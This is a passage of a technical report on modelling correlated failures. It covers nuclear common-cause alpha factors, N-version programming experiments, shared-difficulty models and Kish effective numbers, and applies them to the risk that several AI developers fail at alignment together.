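Simple division gives an estimate of zero for any event size that has not yet occurred, even if such events can happen. Suppose that 1% of failure events in a group of four involve all four units. A record of 36 events has about a 70% chance (0.99^36) of containing no such event. If it contained one, the estimate would be 2.8%, nearly three times too high, so no record of 36 events can give the correct estimate.

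Analysts deal with this by adding prior information. The usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over sets of fractions that add up to one. An analyst specifies an expected value t_k for each alpha factor and a weight s, which works like a number of imaginary earlier events. After N real events, the estimate is

alpha_k = (n_k + s × t_k) / (N + s).

With no data the estimate equals t_k, and as N grows it approaches the observed fraction.

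American analysts often take the prior from the whole industry's experience. The generic prior for a pair of units, based on records from 1997 to 2015, is equivalent to about 23 imaginary events, with slightly less than half an event counted as a double failure. Its average alpha_2 is 2.05%. For diesel generators that fail to start, the prior raises the estimate of alpha_2 from 0.68% to 0.87%. For generators that fail while taking up their load, the records contain only 0.17 of a double failure among about 175 events, and the prior more than triples the estimate, from 0.10% to 0.32%.

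### Fewer failures and finer categories

Types of equipment appear to differ more in how they fail together than was assumed. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains the NRC's failure database, estimated separate priors for several types of component. Average alpha factors for pumps and generators were about 40 to 70% below the generic ones. Those for valves were 20 to 100% above, and those for strainers, which filter debris from cooling water, were two to three times higher. The laboratory plans to use component-specific priors in its next regular update, which covers 2011 to 2025.

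The data for these estimates are disappearing because the equipment has become more reliable. The table gives the counts that Ma and colleagues report.

| Period | Common-cause events | Events that failed the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 2 |

Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become harder and harder to make, and suggest that a new method may be necessary.

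Analysts still have reasons to divide the remaining events by cause. When one pump at a plant fails because of poor maintenance, the NRC asks how likely the second pump was to fail as well. The ordinary alpha factors are estimated from events that include floods and design errors, which are unrelated to that plant's maintenance. Operators objected to this, and O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, proposed a version of the model that accounts for causes. The NRC later adopted the idea for assessing individual events.

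The causal alpha factor model sorts failures into five groups (component, design, environment, human and other) and calculates alpha factors within each group. If 80 failures came from wear, one of them shared, and 20 came from the environment, two of them shared, the causal alpha factors would be 1.25% and 10%. Weighting them by the number of failures in each group gives 0.8 × 1.25% + 0.2 × 10% = 3%, which is the ordinary alpha factor.

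In the real data, environmental causes had prior alpha factors two to three times the generic values, while causes inside the component had factors about half the generic values. This is plausible, since seaweed in the cooling water affects every pump and a worn bearing usually affects only one. For AI developers, it suggests asking first what kind of failure they are modeling. A defect in one company's own code and a defect in a method that every company uses would need very different alpha factors, so an average would be inaccurate for both.

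In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) object mainly that the database allows only one cause per failure, while real failures have chains of causes. They work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, and for the reactor maker Westinghouse. In an example they take from an NRC report, a pump fails because of high humidity, which came from a steam leak and reached the pump's controls because maintenance staff had not sealed a cabinet. The event could reasonably be classified under environment or human error. They also found events for which the database gives one cause in the entry for the shared failure and a different one in the entries for the individual units.

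Coding can distort the results for failures with unknown causes. Among these, the database lists two common-cause events and 437.6 independent failures. Wishart and colleagues doubt that unexplained failures are really less likely to be shared. Investigators probably work harder to explain an event that disabled several units, so fewer of those events remain unexplained.

Dividing the data five ways also leaves very little in each category. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. (An error factor of 20 means the value could plausibly be roughly twenty times higher or lower than the middle estimate.) Wishart and colleagues would treat anything above 20 as undetermined and ask experts for a judgement instead. Ma and colleagues similarly prefer estimates with component-specific priors, which they regard as less uncertain than the causal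 ones.

### Using a set of priors

When data are this thin, the choice of prior can determine the result. Troffaes and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Dana Kelly and Corwin Atwood, who had compared many priors for it. In a group of four units, there were 36 failure events, of which 35 involved one unit, one involved two, and none involved three or four. The table shows what three priors imply for events that involve all four units. The last column applies the resulting average alpha factors to four developers with p = 0.1.

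| Prior | Estimated share of events that fail all four | Chance that one cause fails all four developers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shares of 95%, 3%, 1.5% and 0.5%, weight 10 | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| The same expected shares, weight 2 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Equal shares of 25%, weight 4 | 2.5% | 0.85% |

The same 36 events give answers that differ by a factor of nearly 100. Troffaes and colleagues call the variation between priors "somewhat alarming".

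Their remedy, adapted from a model by the statistician Peter Walley, is to use a set of priors and report the lowest and highest estimates that result. The analyst gives a range for each expected share and for the weight s, choosing the range for s by considering how quickly imagined evidence should change an opinion. The upper value of s is the number of single-unit failures that would halve the highest probability assigned to multiple failures. The lower value is the number of multiple failures that would halve the lowest probability assigned to single-unit failures.

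Troffaes and colleagues suggest values of s from 1 to 10. They reject the conventional value of 2 here because it lets a few dozen events without a triple or quadruple failure push the estimates for those failures almost to zero. With s between 1 and 10, and the expected shares from the first row of the table, the estimate for quadruple failures lies between 0.014% and 0.109%. The estimate for double failures, of which there was one, lies between 2.78% and 2.83%. The interval for quadruple failures is proportionally much wider because the data contain none.

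The method works well when some shared failures have occurred. Troffaes and colleagues apply it to an invented but realistic case of two power lines that supply the same customers. In 12 years there were 11 failures, three of which disabled both lines. In national statistics, 10% to 20% of failures are double failures. The method estimates 0.19 to 0.24 double failures per year, which is precise enough for planning. The observed rate of 0.25 is just above this range because the national figures lower the estimate.

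A set of priors can still be too narrow. The interval of 0.014% to 0.109% excludes the 2.5% from the equal-shares prior because the analyst initially expected only 0.5% of events to involve all four units. If the analyst had allowed an expected share of up to 25%, the upper bound would have been 5.4%. The method shows how prior opinions affect the result, but someone still has to decide which opinions are reasonable.

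### Ten developers with nothing on record

No AI developer has had a failure that killed 100 million people, so N and every n_k are zero. With a Dirichlet prior, the formula then gives t_k, the analyst's starting value.

A longer period without catastrophe would not change this. Alpha factors describe what happens when a failure occurs, so a year without failures doesn't show how many developers a failure would have involved. It can only lower the estimate of p. In the version of the model that uses failure rates, if the prior carries the weight of three years of observation, six failure-free years reduce the expected rate to a third of its original value. Even this reduction is justified only if the systems released in those years could have caused a catastrophe.

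There is also no neutral prior. Giving each of the ten possible sizes of failure event an equal share of 10%, for example, would mean that events involve 5.5 developers on average. Single failures would then make up only 0.1 / 5.5 of a developer's failure probability, so beta would be 98%. With p = 0.1, the probability of a cause that fails all ten would be 1.8%, and the any-failure probability would be about 17%.

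A more conventional engineer might suppose that 98% of events involve one developer and divide the remaining 2% equally among events involving two to ten developers. Beta would then be 11%, the probability of a cause that fails all ten would be 0.2%, and the any-failure probability would be about 61%, but no observation distinguishes this prior from the previous one.

If the set of priors allows anything, the all-failure probability for ten developers with p = 0.1 runs from almost zero to 10%, and the any-failure probability from 10% to about 65%. The limits of both ranges are the values for independence and complete dependence, so the model adds nothing to the assumption about p. With the upper weight of 10 that Troffaes and colleagues recommend, it would take ten separate catastrophes, each confined to one developer, to halve the highest probability given to a joint catastrophe.

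Engineers can learn from failures because a pump that breaks in a test harms no one. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is to count less serious failures, such as a safety measure that several companies' systems turn out to lack. Analysts would then have to define the group as well as the events they count. The NRC describes a common-cause component group as a set of units, usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment, that analysts think have a high potential to fail together. It warns that uncertainties in modelling common-cause failures can sometimes lead analysts to overestimate this potential. Ten companies might form one group for a flaw in a published training method, but several smaller groups for a flaw in a supplier's software.

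The nuclear record also shows that it can be unclear what counts as a failure. Wishart and colleagues found that 53 of the 164 common-cause events between 2006 and 2020 were instruments whose settings had drifted out of tolerance. The instruments may have breached a limit without failing to function, and Wishart and colleagues suggest removing these events. Counting AI incidents would raise many more questions of this kind.

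Even a clean count of minor failures would support only a guess about catastrophic ones. Degonish's final alpha factors for diesel generators are 0.87% for failing to start, 0.32% for failing to take up load and 0.91% for failing while running. The highest is nearly three times the lowest, even though all three are for the same type of machine and were estimated with the same prior.

The basic parameters also leave out why failures occur together. Troffaes and colleagues note that the model lumps all sources of dependence into a few numbers. For developers who all face the same unsolved problem, it may be more natural to start by asking how hard that problem might be.

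## Shared difficulty as a source of correlated failure

Units can fail together even when they share no part, supplier or procedure, because they all do the same task and some parts of it are hard for everyone. Software engineers learned this when they borrowed redundancy from hardware. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. The method's supporters expected separate teams to make unrelated mistakes, so that two versions would rarely fail on the same input.

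### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson tested that expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that this screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

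Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Any wrong output counted as a failure on that input. Six programs never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

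Programs from the two universities failed on some of the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they did so on 325. The correlation between their failures is only 0.22, yet the Virginia program failed on 35% of the inputs on which the Irvine program failed, compared with 0.23% of all inputs.

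Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does with limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of any problem are harder and lead different people to make the same errors, and the programmers' lists of the hardest parts were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson's other explanation was that testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones behind.

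### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections and answers them. The critics called the programs casual classroom work, the 200 test cases far too few and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and they cited their own study, in which six teams working in six languages produced very few identical faults.

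Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 test cases were an entry requirement, in addition to the students' own testing. Their programs also failed less often than the earlier UCLA programs with published failure rates, although they conceded that one of those comparisons might be unfair because the UCLA inputs could have been harder. Their more important point was that the six-language UCLA study had counted identical faults and had not tested for independence. Redundancy depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and quite different faults can cause them to do so.

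The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's side came from a later NASA-led experiment. Its 20 programs were developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and they also failed together too often to be independent when run on 921,000 simulated inputs. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the group that reached this result. Knight and Leveson's reply to the critics is one party's account of a bitter argument, but the critics had no test that contradicted it on independence. It remained unclear how much a stricter process would reduce the correlation.

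Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their particular problem, and redundancy still helped in their experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that majority votes among three of the programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some single programs still did better than some of the trios.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the exercise with AI systems in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case filter. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures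 from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. They traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Neither experiment can isolate the effect of difficulty, since AI models also learn from overlapping training data, whereas the human programmers had attended different universities.

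### The Eckhardt–Lee model

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why separately written programs should be expected to fail together. They defined the difficulty of an input, theta, as the proportion of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on that input. If two programmers work separately, their programs fail independently on any given input, each with probability theta. But theta varies between inputs, and nobody knows in advance which input will come next.

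Eckhardt and Lee use two similar coins to illustrate how shared difficulty correlates failures. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give. A tails on one coin is a sign that the condition favours tails, which makes tails more likely on the other.

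In general, let mu be the mean of theta, which is also the failure probability p of a single unit. Two units both fail with probability E[theta²], where E means the average over all values of theta. This equals mu² + Var(theta), and independence would give mu² alone, so the covariance is the variance of theta. Dividing by the variance of a failure indicator gives

rho = Var(theta) / (mu(1 − mu)).

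The same reasoning works for any number of units:

all-failure probability = E[theta^n]

any-failure probability = 1 − E[(1 − theta)^n].

Rho is zero only if every input is equally difficult. A uniformly hard task therefore produces no correlation, while an easy task can produce a lot if a few inputs are much harder than the rest. Rho reaches 1 when theta is always either 0 or 1, so that every unit fails or none does. It can never be negative, because a variance cannot be. For the same p, shared difficulty therefore always makes all the units more likely to fail than under independence, and makes it less likely that at least one fails.

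Shared difficulty can have a very large effect when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a program to fail. The other four have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A random program fails 0.58% of the time, and two random programs both fail 0.37% of the time, which is 110 times the rate if they failed independently.

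Eckhardt and Lee tried a gentler distribution, in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. Under this distribution, a majority vote needed 17 versions to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula. Eckhardt and Lee made up the distribution for illustration because nobody had measured a real one. Measuring theta would require many separately written programs for the same task. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

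### Methods that find different problems hard

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, everyone finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the difficulty depend on the method. If one team uses method A and another uses method B, then

probability that both fail = mu_A × mu_B + Cov(theta_A, theta_B).

Unlike the variance, the covariance can be negative. This happens if the inputs that method A handles badly tend to be those that method B handles well. The two teams then fail together less often than independent teams would.

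Suppose aligning an advanced AI system is difficult in one of two ways, each equally likely. Method A fails with probability 15% under the first kind of difficulty and 5% under the second, and for method B the figures are reversed. Every developer then has a 10% chance of failing. Two developers who both use method A will both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.5 × 0.05², or 1.25%. If one uses A and the other uses B, the probability is 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.75%. If their failures were independent, it would be 1%.

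Using different methods slightly raises the probability that at least one of the two developers fails, from 18.75% if they share method A to 19.25%. So diversity helps if a catastrophe requires every system to fail, but slightly hurts if one failure is enough.

Negative correlation may be mostly a theoretical possibility. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the Knight–Leveson data and a negative one from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, though Littlewood and colleagues describe that experiment as rather contrived. It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that if two methods are equally good on average but differ in which inputs are hard for them, two programs from different methods are less likely to fail together than two from the same method. However, methods are seldom equally good, and the harm from choosing a worse one for variety can outweigh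 the benefit.

### One unknown difficulty for every developer

A tester can draw a million inputs and see how theta varies, but AI developers face a single alignment problem and do not know how hard it is. Anthropic, one of those developers, wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that building safe advanced systems could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. The survey answers on extinction risk described earlier vary just as widely, although they also reflect opinions about matters other than alignment.

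Theta is the probability that a developer's attempt fails given the problem's actual difficulty. The overall failure probability, p, is the average of theta over every level of difficulty an estimator thinks possible. Developers are assumed to fail independently once theta is known, which is a strong assumption because they may also share methods and suppliers.

A list of shared components does not capture correlation that comes from difficulty. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who started their beta-factor calculation for AI auditors from such a list, acknowledge that auditors sharing none of the listed components can still miss the same hard cases. Even a human reviewer and an AI system may do so. Giving ten AI developers separate suppliers would therefore not remove this part of their correlation.

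Correlation in the world also differs from correlation that exists only because an estimator does not know a common p. Successive flips of a bent coin are independent. Someone who knows the coin's probability of tails learns nothing about the next flip from the last one, but someone who does not know it should consider tails more likely after seeing tails. The flips are therefore correlated for the second person, although nothing connects them physically.

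The excess of joint failures that Knight and Leveson counted was a property of the programs, since anyone who ran them on a fresh million inputs would find a similar excess. If alignment has one fixed difficulty and developers otherwise fail independently, their failures are correlated only because we don't know that difficulty, just as tosses of a bent coin are correlated when we don't know its bias. A person who knew the shared failure probability theta would use the formulas for independence, with theta in place of p.

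Both kinds of correlation change a forecast in the same way, but different actions reduce them. Better evidence about how hard alignment is would reduce the correlation that comes from ignorance, and could move the estimate of p sharply up or down. Having developers use different suppliers would reduce only the correlation in the world. A high correlation between AI models' errors on thousands of test questions also belongs to this second kind, and it does not measure how uncertain anyone should be about the difficulty of alignment.

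### Ten developers with a beta distribution

Statisticians often use a beta distribution with parameters a and b to describe an unknown probability. Its mean is a / (a + b), and the resulting correlation between any two attempts is 1 / (a + b + 1). For a fixed number of attempts, the number of failures follows a beta-binomial distribution.

Let theta follow a beta distribution with a = 1/9 and b = 1. Its mean is 0.1, as in the earlier examples, and rho is 9/19, or 0.474. This distribution represents the view that alignment is probably easy but might be very hard. It gives a 60% chance that theta is below 1% and a 7% chance that it is above 50%.

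For this distribution, the average of theta^n is 1 / (1 + 9n). The probability that all ten developers fail is therefore 1/91, or 1.1%. The probability that none of them fails is a product of ten fractions,

9/10 × 18/19 × 27/28 × … × 90/91 = 72.9%,

so at least one fails with probability 27.1%. Exactly one fails with probability 8.1%, and between two and nine fail with probability 17.9%.

The 27.1% figure is an average over very different possibilities. If theta is 0.2%, the median of the distribution, the chance that at least one of the ten fails is only 2%. If theta is 50%, that chance is 99.9%. Given these beliefs, there is a 60% chance that the true any-failure probability is below 10% and a 16% chance that it is above 90%.

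The next table shows how the answers change with the amount of uncertainty about theta. The mean is 0.1 in every row, and the last column gives the probability that a tenth attempt fails after nine safe ones.

| Belief about theta | Rho | At least one of ten fails | All ten fail | Tenth fails after nine safe attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.1 | 0 | 65.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Beta distribution, a = 1, b = 9 | 0.091 | 52.6% | about 1 in 92,000 | 5.3% |
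| Beta distribution, a = 1/9, b = 1 | 0.474 | 27.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

With the beta distribution in the last row, the probability that all developers fail keeps falling as their number grows, reaching 0.55% with twenty. Unlike in the beta-factor model, this probability has no floor above zero, because theta is almost certainly less than 1, so each extra developer has some chance of succeeding.

### What safe attempts show

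If the ten attempts take place one after another, each safe one is evidence that the problem is easy. Safe attempts are more probable when theta is small, so they shift the distribution towards small values. For a beta distribution, the update is simple, because k safe attempts just add k to b. The next attempt then fails with probability a / (a + b + k), and with a = 1/9 and b = 1 this is

1 / (10 + 9k).

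The first attempt fails with probability 10%. If it is safe, the probability that the second fails drops to 1/19, or 5.3%. After three safe attempts, the probability that the next one fails is 2.7%, and after nine it is 1/91, or 1.1%. (The probability that all ten fail is also 1/91, but only because b = 1.) Each fraction in the product above is the probability that an attempt is safe given that all earlier ones were, so the 27.1% already includes this learning. If the first attempt failed and people were still able to make a second, the second would fail with probability 52.6%.

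Most of the reassurance after nine safe attempts comes from the initial beliefs. Before any attempt, the beta distribution already gave a 46% chance that theta was below one in a thousand. Without those beliefs, nine successes show with 99% confidence only that theta is below about 40%. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a protection system would have to work about 4,600 times in a row to show with the same confidence that it fails no more than once in a thousand uses.

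The evidence is weaker if failures take time to appear. A system might behave well for years before causing a disaster, so a developer might count an attempt as safe too early when deciding whether to go ahead. If only half of failures showed up in time, the next attempt after nine apparently safe ones would have a 2.2% probability of failure, twice the earlier figure. If all the attempts happen at once, developers cannot learn from any of them before making the others.

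Safe attempts with one method may also provide little evidence that another is safe, and can even be slight evidence that it is not. In the example with two kinds of difficulty, a success by a developer using method A makes it more likely that the difficulty is of the kind that A handles well and B handles badly. The failure probability of a developer using method B therefore rises slightly, from 10% to 10.3%.

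The inference is least reliable when later systems are more capable than earlier ones. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software. Past performance predicts future performance only if conditions stay similar, and a change to a program can introduce new faults, so the cautious course is to treat the changed program as new and count only the failure-free use since the change. Training a much more powerful AI system is a far larger change than editing a few lines of code. Nine systems that were too weak to cause a catastrophe would not count as safe attempts.

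Intermediate cases depend on how likely it is that the old difficulty still applies. Suppose nine attempts have been safe and there is an even chance that the tenth system is similar enough to face the same theta. Otherwise it faces a new problem, with theta drawn again from the original distribution. The tenth attempt then fails with probability 0.5 × 1.1% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 5.5%. If the problem is certainly new, the probability returns to 10%, or higher if a stronger system is harder to align than the earlier ones seemed before anyone had tried.

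## The design effect and the Kish effective number

Ten developers whose failures are correlated provide less information about their common failure probability than ten independent developers would. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an average. Leslie Kish introduced the term in 1965. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the Kish effective number, the number of independent answers that would produce an equally precise average.

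### The variance of an average

Suppose there are n quantities, each with variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation rho. They could be survey answers, experts' errors or failure indicators. The variance of their sum is the n separate variances plus the covariances. There are n(n − 1) of these, counting each pair in both orders, and each equals rho × σ². So

variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1) × rho × σ².

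Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1) rho].

If the quantities were independent, the variance would be σ² / n, so the expression in square brackets is the design effect. An average of n_eff independent quantities has variance σ² / n_eff, and setting the two variances equal gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) rho).

This equals n when rho is 0 and 1 when rho is 1. If rho is positive, n_eff approaches 1/rho as n grows. The reason is clearer when the variance of the average takes the form

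rho × σ² + (1 − rho) × σ² / n.

Increasing n shrinks the second term, because the deviations specific to each quantity cancel, but it does not reduce the first term, which comes from variation that all the quantities share.

### Households in the same village

Survey organisations save on travel by choosing a few areas and interviewing several households in each. In *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook, Kalton, Brick and Lê give an example with 100 households in five areas, which contribute 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households. The correlation between households in the same area is 0.05. If every area contributed the average of 20, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the effective number of households would be about 51. But the largest area contains more than half of the correlated pairs, and a formula that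 allows for the unequal sizes gives a design effect of 2.25 and an effective number of 44.

Interviewing more households in the same five areas could never raise the effective number above 5 / 0.05, or 100. Adding areas would raise it without limit, because each new area is independent of the others. Ten developers who are all correlated with each other resemble households in one area, with no independent second area to add.

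Rho also depends on the question, so questions answered by the same people can have different design effects. Kalton and colleagues report values near zero for age and sex, 0.03 to 0.05 for some other variables, and much higher ones for access to a village clinic, which everyone in a village either has or lacks. Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, examined eight surveys from five countries and found that rho could differ a hundredfold between questions in the same survey.

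Kish and colleagues also warned against carrying a design effect from one survey to another, because it depends on the number of people interviewed per area. With a rho of 0.10 and 50 people per area, the design effect is 5.9. For a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the same sample, or about ten people per area, they would expect only about 2.1. Rho is more stable, so they recommended transferring rho and recalculating the design effect. Similarly, if a measurement on nine AI models can be applied to ten developers at all, it is by transferring its rho and recalculating the effective number.

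### What a crowd of experts can add

The same formula limits how much anyone can learn by consulting more experts. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) models experts whose estimates of an unknown quantity have correlated, normally distributed errors. Broomell and Budescu explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* that Clemen and Winkler asked how many independent experts would leave a decision maker with the same remaining uncertainty as n correlated ones. When every expert is equally accurate and every pair equally correlated, the answer is again n / (1 + (n − 1) rho).

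Clemen and Winkler described the resulting limits on precision as remarkably low. Broomell and Budescu report correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 between experts in economic modelling. If economists' errors had a correlation of 0.82, a thousand economists would be worth only 1.2 independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called it surprising that an additional correlated expert usually contributes very little.

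Forecasters' opinions can be correlated even when their errors are not. Two excellent forecasters agree closely because both are close to the truth, and their small errors may still be independent. When rho is the correlation between opinions, as in a formula that Hogarth published in 1978, the expression n / (1 + (n − 1) rho) is instead the factor by which averaging raises the squared correlation between the forecast and the truth.

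Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many pages the magazine had sold each year. The average correlation between their estimates was 0.60, so the expression gives an effective number of 1.6. Averaging all 13 people's estimates should make the correlation with the true figures about 26% higher than a typical individual's. Averaging the estimates of an unlimited number of similar colleagues would make it only 29% higher.

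### The ten developers

The ten developers have a rho of 0.474 under both a beta factor of 0.5 and the more spread-out of the two beta distributions for shared difficulty. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.474, or 5.26, and the Kish effective number is 10 / 5.26, or 1.9. At the same rho, adding developers can't raise the effective number above 1 / 0.474, or 2.1.

| Number of developers | rho = 0.091 | rho = 0.2 | rho = 0.474 |
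|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Limit | 11.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

At a rho of 0.474, the second developer adds 0.4 to the effective number, and the next eight together add about 0.5. Even a rho of 0.091 nearly halves the effective number of ten developers. Small correlations matter more as a group grows because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of members.

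### When some pairs are more correlated than others

Real developers would not all be equally correlated, but the derivation still works if rho is the average correlation over all pairs, as Maurice Kendall showed in his foreword to the report by Kish and colleagues. The formula is then exact for a plain average of quantities with equal variances, however much the correlations vary.

Two other measures start from the correlation matrix, the n-by-n table of correlations between all pairs. Its eigenvalues are n numbers that add up to n, and each shows how much of the total variation follows one pattern, such as several developers failing together. One measure is n divided by the largest eigenvalue, which gets smaller as a single pattern dominates more. If the strongest pattern accounts for half the variation, the result is 2. This measure never exceeds the Kish number, and it equals the Kish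 number if no correlation is negative and every developer has the same average correlation with the others.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) checked the Kish number for a panel of AI judges (2.18) against the eigenvalue figure (2.16). The close match suggests the arithmetic is right, but otherwise shows only that the judges were about equally correlated with the rest of the panel, which would also be true if they formed two equally large blocs.

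The participation ratio uses all the eigenvalues. It is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, which works out as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × the average squared correlation).

The participation ratio estimates how many patterns of error matter. Because it squares the correlations, it ignores their signs. Two forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 get a participation ratio of 1.6, as do two with a correlation of −0.5. The Kish effective numbers for the two pairs are 1.3 and 4, respectively, because negatively correlated errors tend to cancel in an average.

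Suppose five of the ten developers share a supplier and have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while the other five are independent of everyone. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.2. The table compares this case with one in which all ten developers are equally correlated.

| Measure | All pairs at 0.474 | Five at 0.9, five independent |
|---|---|---|
| Kish number, from the average correlation | 1.9 | 3.6 |
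| n divided by the largest eigenvalue | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Participation ratio | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Kish number with the best possible weights | 1.9 | 6.1 |

The last row applies to an average whose weights minimise its variance. This average gives much less weight to each of the five similar developers, and the result of 6.1 is close to the common-sense count of five separate developers plus one group. Someone combining expert opinions can choose such weights, so 6.1 is the relevant figure for them. It is not the relevant figure for catastrophe risk, because a catastrophe at one developer counts in full even if four others use the same supplier.

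### Unequal weights

Another formula named after Kish gives the design effect of unequal weights and does not involve correlation. Suppose a country has 80% of its people in one region and 20% in another, and a survey interviews 1,000 people in each. To represent the country, each answer from the larger region must count four times as much as one from the smaller. The design effect is the number of interviews times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. Here it is 1.36, so the 2,000 interviews are equivalent to about 1,471 equally weighted ones.

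Kalton and colleagues warn that the formula assumes equal variances in the two regions and weights unrelated to the answers. The formula never gives a design effect below 1, but interviewing more people where opinions vary most can make a survey more precise than a simple random sample. In one of their examples, the true design effect is 0.67.

For AI developers, weights matter if the goal is to measure the share of AI use that depends on a failed system. If one developer had 55% of the market and the other nine had 5% each, the effective number of developers would be 3.1 even if their failures were independent.

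Kish proposed multiplying the two design effects when a survey has both clusters and unequal weights. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, proved that under a simple model with clusters of equal size, the product is never smaller than the true design effect. However, the product can be far too large. With a rho of 0.474 and the same market shares, it gives an effective number of 0.6 developers, while the exact calculation gives 1.6.

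### What the number measures

For developers, the average is the share of the ten that fail. Its expected value is 10% whatever the correlation. Its standard deviation is 9.5 percentage points if failures are independent and 21.8 points if rho is 0.474. The effective number of 1.9 means only that a hypothetical group of 1.9 independent developers would have the same standard deviation.

The effective number also depends on which quantity the average estimates. In the shared-difficulty model, developers fail independently given theta, so the share that fail estimates theta as well as ten independent attempts would. It is a much worse estimate of p, and the effective number of 1.9 applies to p.

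Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, argue that an effective number means little unless its target is specified. They had 32 AI models answer language questions that many people had also answered, and compared their answers with the distribution of human answers. The 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task, when judged by how closely the panel's answers matched that distribution, and 4.2 to 6.5 when judged by how varied the models' deviations from it were. The usual calculation from right and wrong answers gave about two.

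Li and colleagues also constructed a case in which the participation ratio and the Kish number rank two panels of four judges in opposite orders. The first panel consists of two pairs of identical judges, and the pairs are independent of each other. In the second, every two judges have a correlation of 0.5. The second panel looks more diverse because its participation ratio is 2.3, compared with 2 for the first. But its Kish number is 1.6 instead of 2, and its average has a squared error 25% larger.

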